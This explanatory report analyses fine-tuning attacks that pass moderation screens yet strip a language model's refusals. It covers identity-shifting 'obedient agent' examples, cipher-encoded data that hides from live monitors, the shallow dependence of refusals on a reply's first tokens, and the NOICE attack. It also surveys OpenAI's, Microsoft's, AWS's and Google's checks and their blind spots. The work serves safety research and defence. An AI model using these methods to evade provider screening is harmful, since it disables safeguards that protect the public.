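# Fine-tuning data that passes moderation and still weakens a model's safety

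## How a fine-tuning service works and what its checks can see

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses fine-tune models to write in their house style or handle their own kind of task more reliably. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune their models by January 2024 or had announced plans to.

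Developers also train their models to refuse requests that the developer's rules forbid, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, so providers screen the examples that customers upload. Screening catches openly harmful text but can miss other examples that weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on a handful of examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic. The resulting model followed almost any harmful instruction they gave it.

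### What the customer uploads and what comes back

A fine-tuning API trains a closed model on a customer's uploaded file and lets the customer use the result. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes a typical arrangement. The customer prepares a text file of at least ten example conversations, one per line, then chooses an OpenAI model to start from and submits the job. Each example pairs a prompt with the reply the customer wants. Training takes minutes or hours, after which the customer gets a name to use when sending requests to the new model. The weights stay with OpenAI. The company recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, so a file can be short enough for one person to read through. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. Its *Deprecations* page gives 6 January 2027 as the date from which even active customers cannot start new jobs, though models already fine-tuned will keep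 running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

### What training optimises

Suppose the file has m examples. In example i, let s be the system message (a standing instruction about the assistant's role), u the user's message and a the reply. Let θ stand for the model's original weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Qi and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

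Here p is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, would produce exactly the reply in the file. The quantity −log p is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.1 when p is 90%, and it falls to zero as p approaches one. Training searches for the change in weights that makes the replies in the file, taken together, as probable as possible.

The sum has no term for refusals. Unless the customer's file happens to include cases where the assistant declines, nothing in the objective rewards the model for keeping that behaviour. The sum also runs over the whole file. Training works through it in small batches, and for each batch it computes which way to move the weights so that those replies become likelier, then moves them a little. In its plainest form the total change after T steps is

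$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

where ℓ is an example's term in the objective, B the batch used at step t and η the size of the step. Each direction is worked out at the current weights, which earlier examples have already moved, so the effect of one example depends on the company it keeps. A hundred examples may each push the weights only slightly. Those pushes may cancel out, or they may add up along one line.

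A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not, by category. A provider that applies one to a training file gets a score for each example, and the file passes if every score stays below some threshold. The research literature calls this per-example check "pointwise". It judges each example separately, although the fine-tuned model is the product of all the examples together. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no refinement of such checks can overcome this limitation.

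### Why refusals give way

Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons in 2023 why fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The other was a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training only for helpfulness makes the model less cautious.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the version without safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending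 on the phrase. Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to come from the opening. When they fine-tuned the chat model on 100 openly harmful examples, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps, and the first tokens changed most. A moderation classifier would probably catch such data, so the experiment shows how fragile the refusals are but reveals little about screening.

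*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness through the wording of refusals. In two models' replies to 1,000 ordinary instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared about 1% of the time. In their replies to 1,000 harmful instructions, the most common opening appeared over 20% of the time, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its replies with the same words. Training a model to give one fixed refusal was also much like training it to give an arbitrary fixed sentence. The model learned both within roughly 100 steps, and both produced gradients of similar size, several times larger than those from a reply written for the particular request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stock refusals are easy to learn and, for the same reason, easy to lose. Safety training lasted better when the replies explained why a request was harmful.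 But stock phrasing can be only part of the problem, because even the best of the nine Qwen2.5-7B variants they compared, which was trained with such explanations, gave harmful replies to 58.7% of test requests after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracks the internal directions along which a model's state moves when it refuses. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples steadily weakened the model's activity along these directions, and the weight updates disrupted them, so the damage is more targeted than generic forgetting would predict. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how harmless data can also weaken safety. In this account, training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics problems, first moves the weights in directions that barely affect safety. The curvature of the training objective then bends the path towards directions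 that do.

The customer's own results may show none of this. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) brings together a set of experiments in which researchers mixed a growing share of harmful examples into a file for a simple text-classification task. The model became more harmful as the share grew, but its accuracy on the task hardly changed.

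### What each side controls and knows

A threat model sets out what the attacker and the defender can each do and know. Here the customer chooses the training data and can later send the finished model any questions, but controls little else. In the 2023 experiments on OpenAI's service, the customer could set only the number of passes through the data, and Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls no settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of access an attacker may have, including this one, in which the attacker can only upload data and watch the output.

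The provider has the training file, runs the training, and can log the conversations that follow. It also has both the original model and the fine-tuned one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) treats this as an advantage for the defender, because a tester can put the same question to both models and compare the replies.

The provider doesn't know why a customer uploads a file. Huang and colleagues separate customers who upload harmful data on purpose from those who collected it without noticing, and they think the second group is more common. Deliberate attackers may also have different goals. Egler and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the model's help with something harmful. Huang and colleagues also consider one who wants to get the provider into legal trouble by drawing harmful answers from a model that runs on its servers.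 A file that trains an assistant to follow instructions without fuss could come from a firm with impatient staff or from someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

### Four places to check

The provider can check the file before training starts, when intervening takes the fewest resources. Microsoft, for example, stops a training job when harmful content in the data exceeds a set severity. The provider can check examples individually or use a dataset-level check, which looks at many examples together. But no fine-tuned model exists yet, so the provider can only predict the file's effect.

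During training, the provider can mix in examples of refusals, drop suspicious examples, or limit how far the probabilities of the first few tokens may move. The 2024 paper on shallow safety training found that this last constraint reduced the damage from fine-tuning attacks. The provider could also repeat its full safety training after every job, but Huang and colleagues point out that this would cost too much and might spoil the customisation the customer wanted.

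A post-training check tests the finished model before the customer may use it, usually by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Unlike a screen of the training file, this test measures the combined effect of all the examples, but it can miss harmful behavior that its requests don't trigger. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned models with eight attacks from the literature, and many of these models appeared fairly safe when given plain requests. The harmful behavior appeared under attack-specific elicitation, meaning tests that use the format or encoding found in the training data. Microsoft tests finished models before deployment, and according to its *Safety checks* page, OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

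Last, the provider can monitor live conversations by running a classifier over the prompts and replies. This gives the provider its closest view of the customer's purpose, because it can see what the customer actually asks for. But the customer already has the model by then, and if the customer and the model communicate in a cipher, the classifier receives only ciphertext. Egler and colleagues aim to stop a harmful model before release and leave live monitoring to future work.

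### A harmless file, line by line

According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation classifier returns a single true-or-false flag for each piece of text, along with a true-or-false value and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A hardware shop, for example, might upload 50 old customer chats to train a model to handle new ones. Four lines might get the following results, with invented scores.

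| Customer's message | Reply in the file | Flagged | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when an order will arrive | Gives the delivery date | No | Under 0.01 |
| Asks whether an opened drill can go back | Explains the 30-day rule | No | Under 0.01 |
| Complains about a late driver, with insults | Apologises and offers a refund | No | Harassment, 0.35 |
| Asks how to get past a neighbour's lock | Declines and suggests calling a locksmith | Yes | Illicit, 0.60 |

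The only flagged line is the one in which the assistant refuses. That is plausible, because OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Each row stands alone, so the output doesn't show that 49 of the 50 replies do what the customer asked, that one declines, or that most open in the same cheerful way. If the shop deletes the flagged line, the rest of the file passes, but it no longer contains an example of declining. The trained model might not refuse any less often, since a file this small and dull may change very little. The scores can't show whether refusals would drop, so someone would have to train the model and test it.

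Three kinds of training data can pass moderation and still weaken a model's safety. Identity-shifting examples are harmless-looking conversations that train a model to respond as an assistant that always obeys. Encoded data is written in a cipher or hidden inside other text, so a reader who doesn't know the scheme cannot see its meaning. Ordinary data is harmless, but according to *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), even a small dataset of it can significantly weaken a model's safety.

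### Measuring harm and measuring mistakes

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5, and counted only replies graded 5 as successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a similar five-point scale but counted every reply graded 3 or higher, so the same replies could produce quite different rates under the two methods.

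Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the measurements must be valid. Validity depends heavily on the judge, which only stands in for the rule or policy that defines harm. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that no sample size would fix. Their paper covers attacks through prompts and leaves out fine-tuning because the set-up differs, but both conditions apply easily to fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models across random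 seeds and sampling settings, and finds that fine-tuning makes evaluation results less consistent. These problems probably make a five-point gap between two papers unreliable, but they don't explain a jump from 1.5% to 87.9% within one experiment.

Evaluating a check requires both its detection rate, the share of harmful fine-tuning jobs it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs it wrongly flags. Many checks produce a risk score, and the provider chooses the threshold for flagging a job. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers. Since most customers are presumably honest, even a low false positive rate can flag many harmless jobs. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious, and its check catches half of the malicious ones at a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 10 malicious jobs and about 100 harmless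 ones.

Ordinary data also makes it hard to say which jobs are harmless. A well-meaning customer can upload a file with nothing harmful in it and still end up with a model that refuses less than before. Egler and colleagues label such jobs benign, and they attribute some of their detector's apparent false positives to real weaknesses it found in the resulting models.

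## What OpenAI and other providers check, and the closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI checks fine-tuning jobs at three of the four points where a provider can. It screens the uploaded file, tests the finished model and monitors how customers use it. Its guide describes the model tests in some detail, but developers know about the file screen mostly from the error message they receive when a job fails.

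### OpenAI's screen of the file

A developer copied that message into *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, a file may be blocked because it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it tries to make the model produce output that violates them. The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates a few such examples, but the message gives no number.

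Li, Wang and Li (2025) describe a stricter rule in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, writing that OpenAI rejects the whole job if its filter flags a single example. They state this in one sentence and report no experiment that varies the number of flagged examples, so it is hard to tell how firmly they established it. Their account and OpenAI's wording could also both be accurate, since OpenAI may send the same message however many examples it flags, or its limit may depend on how serious the violation is. It seems to have judged images by severity. In another forum thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a person who appears to work for OpenAI explained that the company skipped some images and blocked the whole file only for outright violations.

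The difference matters to honest customers, because under a one-strike rule the risk of a false alarm grows with the size of the file. Suppose the screen wrongly flags each harmless example with probability q, independently of the others. A rule that rejects a file for one flag will then reject a harmless file of n examples with probability

$$P(\text{rejected}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is 0.1%, a file of 50 examples has about a 5% chance of rejection and a file of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A rule that allowed ten flags per 1,000 examples would almost never reject the larger file by mistake, but it would also admit up to ten harmful examples. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, ten harmful examples were enough to weaken a model's refusals, though ten would probably do less damage mixed with a thousand harmless examples than on their own.

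The part of the message about model output could mean that OpenAI runs a dataset-level check, looking at many examples together to judge what a file would teach a model. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe such a check, and the phrase may only cover single examples in which the assistant's reply breaks the rules.

### OpenAI's tests of the finished model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories in which OpenAI tests the new model's behaviour after training. Nine describe a kind of content: threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit advice, self-harm instructions, expressions of self-harm intent, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and violence. The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data, which OpenAI defines only as material of that kind that violates its policies. The public moderation classifier also has 13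 categories, but they differ from these and don't include propaganda, for example.

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category and blocks the model from deployment if too many of the tested examples in any one category fail. A model that becomes much worse in a single category will therefore fail, but one that becomes slightly worse in all thirteen could pass. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, the number of test requests or how it grades the replies, so nobody outside the company can compare its thresholds with the attack success rates in research papers.

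Separate thresholds also make the result depend partly on chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI sends 100 requests per category and allows five failures in each. A model with a true failure rate of 3% in every category has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit in any given category. Over 13 categories, the chance of exceeding at least one limit is about two in three. The same model could therefore pass one round of testing and fail the next. A larger set of test requests would make this less likely, but at a higher cost for each job.

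When a model fails the test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short and suggests adding training examples for them. It recommends its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as a source of ideas. This helps a customer whose harmless file has accidentally weakened the model's refusals see where to add examples of declining, but it also gives a deliberate attacker some information about what the test caught. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, though its deprecations page lists 30 November 2026 as the closing date for OpenAI's evaluation tool and directs users to Promptfoo instead.

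OpenAI announced in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models, including after deployment, and monitors their use. It did not say how often it repeats the tests or what happens to a model that begins to fail them. Several research teams, including Li, Wang and Li's, report that harmful models passed the tests.

### Microsoft's two evaluations

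Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform, and runs its own checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft evaluates the training data before training and the model afterward, checking both for violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the data fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories. If it passes, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates a conversation with it, using the approach it applies to its base models. A model whose replies are harmful more often than an acceptable rate cannot be deployed. Microsoft does not charge for the training run if either the data or the model fails.

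OpenAI's list includes illicit advice, but Microsoft's has no category for advice on committing crimes. If Microsoft tests only for what it lists, a model that had learned to help with fraud could pass the evaluation as long as it still declined requests for violent or sexual material. Microsoft may well test for more, but its documentation gives customers no reason to think that a pass covers fraud.

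Customers cannot change the thresholds for these evaluations. Azure lets some organisations adjust the content filters on deployed models, but those adjustments do not affect the fine-tuning checks. Microsoft runs the evaluations in private workspaces in the same broad geographic area as the customer's Azure resource, does not store training data for them, and logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's data, but if a model later turned out to answer harmful requests, Microsoft would have no logged score to show how narrowly the model had passed.

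### Amazon, Google and Thinking Machines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its cloud service Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026), a draft for the company's European cloud, divides a Bedrock fine-tuning job into validation, data processing and training. It lists no stage after training in which AWS tests the finished model's refusals.

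AWS puts more of its documented effort into monitoring live use. It describes automated classifiers that look for harmful content in users' inputs and models' outputs, and it reserves the right to run them on fine-tuned models. No employee reviews or has access to the conversations. For training files, AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to consider alerts for jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals) and for sensitive information. This advice is meant to help customers protect their own files from careless staff or intruders, so the alerts do nothing about a customer who wants a harmful model.

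Google lets customers tune its Gemini models. In the console instructions of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer selects a file and starts the job, and the new model is listed as "Succeeded" when training finishes. Google also documents filters that block harmful output. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that they do not directly influence the model's behaviour, and that customers can change the blocking thresholds for some of them. These filters would keep working on a tuned model whose refusals had weakened, because they don't depend on those refusals, but how much they caught would depend partly on the thresholds the customer chose.

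Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers fine-tuning through its Tinker service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker was in private beta in October 2025 and that researchers at Stanford University and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were already using it. The company's *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor customers' use and content through automated or manual review, but do not require it to. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds conditions on using the models and takes precedence if the two documents conflict.

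A provider may also run checks that it does not describe. Publishing a test's categories and thresholds helps honest customers prepare their data, but it also helps attackers, so a provider might reasonably keep them private. Customers and researchers then cannot judge how well the checks work. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, which name their categories, do not publish the thresholds.

### Harmless files that the checks blocked

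Developers have complained for years that these checks reject harmless data. Almost all the evidence comes from posts on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums. These posts cannot be used to estimate a false positive rate, because people whose jobs went through have little reason to post and readers cannot inspect the rejected files. They do show how the checks look to customers who believe their files are clean, and several independently describe the same problems.

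The developer who posted OpenAI's error message was an academic studying how models classify political discourse. The examples included crude language and political debate. The same task had worked with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI blocked it for GPT-4o mini. Support staff advised using the public moderation classifier to find and remove the offending examples. The researcher objected that the new model's results could then not be compared with earlier ones. A second attempt with a public benchmark of Twitter posts produced the same error.

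Other developers in the thread followed the advice about the classifier and still failed. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that the classifier flagged and received the same rejection. Another reported that no example scored above 0.12 in any category. In a separate report, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer set the score limit at 0.001 and found nothing to remove, yet OpenAI rejected the file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o while accepting it for GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes the same problem. Cohen (2024) reported it on Microsoft's service in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*.

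Conversely, one developer had trained successfully with examples that the public classifier flagged. Based on these reports, OpenAI probably screens training files with something other than its public classifier, or with the same classifier under different rules. The screen seems to have been stricter for newer models, since OpenAI accepted the same files for GPT-3.5. A customer who checks a file with the public tool first therefore learns little about whether the job will go through.

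Some complaints concern data that looks harmful but serves a harmless purpose, such as threats used to train a model to detect them. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models. Its training job still failed because the checks found 70 violent examples in the validation file, which holds examples set aside to measure progress. Ayala could not remove them because the classifier needed them. A screen that looks for violent text will keep catching files like this unless it also considers the reply, which in a classification task may be only a label.

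Several developers were most frustrated that OpenAI did not identify the offending lines. One asked how anyone could fix a set of 1,000 examples without knowing which one the system had flagged. Some resorted to trial and error. The error messages that Ayala and Cohen copied from Microsoft's service have a field for line numbers, so Microsoft seems to have chosen differently. Identifying the lines lets an honest customer correct a file in minutes, but it would also show an attacker which examples to disguise.

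Customers have also disputed the tests of finished models. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 reported in 2026 that a $500 job had failed for "harassment" although the data taught a specialised programming language and contained nothing negative. OpenAI's support assistant told the customer that the company had not charged for the failed job. OpenAI tests the finished model's behaviour, and training on harmless data can make a model more willing to produce harassment, so the harmless data does not prove that the verdict was wrong, as the customer believed. The post gives no test results, so the verdict could have been right or wrong.

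The same data can also pass OpenAI's checks one day and fail them later. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer reported that OpenAI had begun to block data it had accepted before. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer repeated a job with the same data, random seed and settings, and the new model failed tests that the earlier one had passed. A fault or change on OpenAI's side is a likelier cause than chance, because a reply in that thread announced that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

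### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it would close self-serve fine-tuning in steps. In November it still listed the same dates, along with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. It had announced the October shutdowns in its model notice of 22 April.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer create jobs |
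| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining active customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

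OpenAI promised that existing fine-tuned models would run until their base model was "deprecated", a word that confused some customers. On the same page, OpenAI defines a deprecated model as one whose retirement it has announced but which still works until its shutdown date. By that definition, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became deprecated on 14 October 2026, when OpenAI announced their retirement, although their fine-tuned versions kept running. A reply in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* explained that by "deprecated" OpenAI means the shutdown date. OpenAI's note that fine-tuned versions follow the shutdown schedule of their base models supports this reading.

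The promise is of little use to customers who train late. OpenAI's guide recommends three models for fine-tuning on example conversations, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and all three will have reached their shutdown dates by 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on 5 January can use it for nine days, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity afterwards, as it does in some cases.

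OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing the service. Sawers (2026) quoted the company's email to developers in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article on the blog of the software company Tessl. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety, and the eight months' notice doesn't suggest an emergency, but OpenAI may have had reasons that it left out of the email.

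Some customers disagreed that prompts could replace training. One person in the forum thread about existing projects, who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters, wrote that prompts and retrieved documents were not enough to keep a character's personality consistent. Sawers also quoted people who thought OpenAI was following the market. One consultant argued that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with giving a strong model better context and tools.

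The closure affects researchers as well as customers. Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and nobody can repeat it there once that model and its fine-tuned versions are no longer available. Researchers will also be unable to test whether OpenAI's later changes to its checks stopped the attacks they had reported. They can still study the same kinds of data on other companies' services and on open models, but the safety training and checks are different.

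### Where customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft continued to offer fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own schedule. In February 2026, before OpenAI's notice, davevoutila (2026) announced on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers, whose number the post put in the hundreds, could continue training those two models. In April, Microsoft (2026) added new features for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's attempts, and made o4-mini training available from more than 13 regions. OpenAI's end date for new jobs applies to its own platform, so it does not by itself end training on Microsoft's.

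Google still offered Gemini tuning in July 2026. In August, AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* still described how to start a job on Amazon Bedrock and how to train an already customised model further. According to Sawers, Bedrock customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. As with OpenAI's service, the provider runs the finished model on its own machines, so it can refuse to release the model, filter its replies or withdraw it later.

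Services built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, work differently. Crusoe, a cloud company, launched such a service in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), the customer chooses a model from a list, uploads a dataset and pays until the model stops improving. Crusoe then returns the trained weights, which the customer can run on Crusoe's machines or download and run elsewhere.

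Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer filter replies or switch the model off, so it can only screen the training file or test the trained model before handing it over. A determined customer could avoid these checks by renting computers and training the same open-weight model there. The checks may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that, and they can warn an honest customer that a harmless file has weakened the model. They protect much less than checks on a closed model, whose weights the customer never receives.

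## Identity-shifting examples that teach a model to obey

Identity-shifting examples are harmless conversations in which the assistant plays an agent who always obeys. Qi and colleagues introduced them in October 2023, in a study published the following year. They used the examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat with Meta's official recipe.

### The 2023 experiment

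The researchers wrote ten conversations by hand. In some, the assistant restated its new identity, and in the others it agreed to an innocent request and fulfilled it. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4, which the researchers had told to grade harmfulness, flagged any of them. OpenAI accepted the file and trained the model on it.

The researchers based their 330 test requests on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The equally weighted categories range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received GPT-4's worst grade, so it excludes replies that would only partly help a wrongdoer. It also counts unlicensed financial advice the same as working malware, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged that it ignores how much damage an answer could do.

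They trained each model for several different lengths of time. The table gives the harmfulness rate before training and after three of these runs.

| Model | Before | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

For comparison, ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The harmless file raised it nearly as much but took more training. The same study found smaller safety losses after training on ordinary public datasets.

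The original models have zeros in the table even though the researchers gave them the same standing instruction to play the obedient role, so the instruction alone doesn't explain why the models complied after training on ten examples of that role. However, the researchers also used the instruction, and the request format from the training file, when they tested the fine-tuned models. The 87.3% is therefore the rate for a model addressed in its new role, and a provider that tested the same model with plain requests might have measured a lower one.

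### Why moderation had nothing to flag

A moderation classifier judges the content of a text, and these ten texts had no harmful content. The examples taught the model a manner of responding, and the harmful material in its later answers came from its original training. Ten conversations about harmless subjects can't teach a model to write malware, but they can change whether it writes malware when someone asks. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the researchers drew the same conclusion from the openly harmful examples, because models fine-tuned on them also answered requests unlike any in the training file. They wrote that fine-tuning seemed to remove the guardrails broadly and reveal behaviour that was already there.

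A more accurate classifier would have helped with the openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues checked 100 of these examples with three public tools. OpenAI's flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while Perspective and Detoxify flagged between 4% and 27%. OpenAI's screen for fine-tuning files let all 100 through. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave every one the worst grade, so a better screen was already possible in 2023. But the same judge found nothing wrong with the identity-shifting examples.

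In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how little the identity-shifting style increases moderation flags. They rewrote a public collection of ordinary prompts and replies in that style and ran both versions through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 10% of the original and 14% of the rewrite. Most of those flags presumably had nothing to do with the attack, so a provider that rejected every file with a similar share of flagged examples would turn away many honest customers.

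A provider could instead look at the manner of the replies, for instance by searching for an assistant that keeps promising obedience. That would catch the 2023 examples, which are conspicuous when read together. It would also flag data from some companies that give their assistant a name and a personality and want it to follow instructions closely. Qi and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and described the likely result as a cat-and-mouse game.

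### How much the first words of a reply explain

The leading explanation for the damage is that a model's refusals depend mostly on how its reply begins. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply, with h₁ its first token and h₍>1₎ everything after it. The probability of the whole reply is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\cdot p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make harmful answers very rare just by teaching the model almost never to start one, even though it would readily finish one once started. Identity-shifting examples train the model to open every reply with agreement, which makes it more likely to start harmful answers again.

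In their 2024 study of shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues tested the second factor by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The model gave a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases when they supplied five tokens, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40. They suggested that ordinary safety training leaves this gap because people who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then decline. They also suggested that training by reward doesn't fill the gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

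The same team then used the explanation to build a defence, which is a stronger test of it. They changed the training objective so that the model could learn from the customer's data but could not move far from its original behaviour in the first few tokens. In effect, they multiplied the training signal at token t by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)]\big)$$

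where y_t is the token in the customer's file, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β_t sets how strict the limit is. At the start of training the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As the new model comes to favour the customer's token more than the original did, the weight falls towards 0 and the push fades. The researchers set β_t high for the first five tokens and low for the rest.

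With ordinary training, identity-shifting examples brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to a harmfulness rate of 79.5% and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, an open Google model, to 83.6%. With the constraint, the rates were 8.1% and 9.1%. The constraint hardly reduced performance on two of the three ordinary tasks that the researchers tried. On the third, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

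These results make it likely that the opening of the reply accounts for most of the damage in identity-shifting, but not all of it, since both models started from 0%. The token-by-token measurements, which showed the first tokens changing most, came from openly harmful training data, so they are only indirect evidence about identity-shifting.

The explanation also concerns a model's behavior, which can differ from what the model represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that let models get partway into a harmful reply and then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The paper reports that the model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply grew longer. The ordinary tokens of the reply carried much less of this signal. A model can thus keep a usable representation of harm well past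 its opening words and still continue the reply.

### NOICE, an attack that leaves the refusal in place

If refusals fail only at the opening of a reply, a provider could protect them by having the original model write that part. Kazdan and colleagues tested this by having the original model write the first 15 tokens of each reply and the fine-tuned model write the rest. The success rate of identity-shifting fell from 73% to 14% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 49% to 17% on Gemma-2-9B-IT, and from 69% to 21% on an open model from Mistral. The researchers concluded that most attacks with harmless data affected only the first few tokens of a reply.

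They then designed an attack, which they named NOICE, that does not depend on the opening. It also trains a manner of responding on harmless data, but it leaves the model's habit of refusing at the start and weakens the link between refusing and stopping. To describe the difference, they split the probability of a harmful reply, H, according to whether the model opens with a refusal, R:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \text{no } R)\,P(\text{no } R)$$

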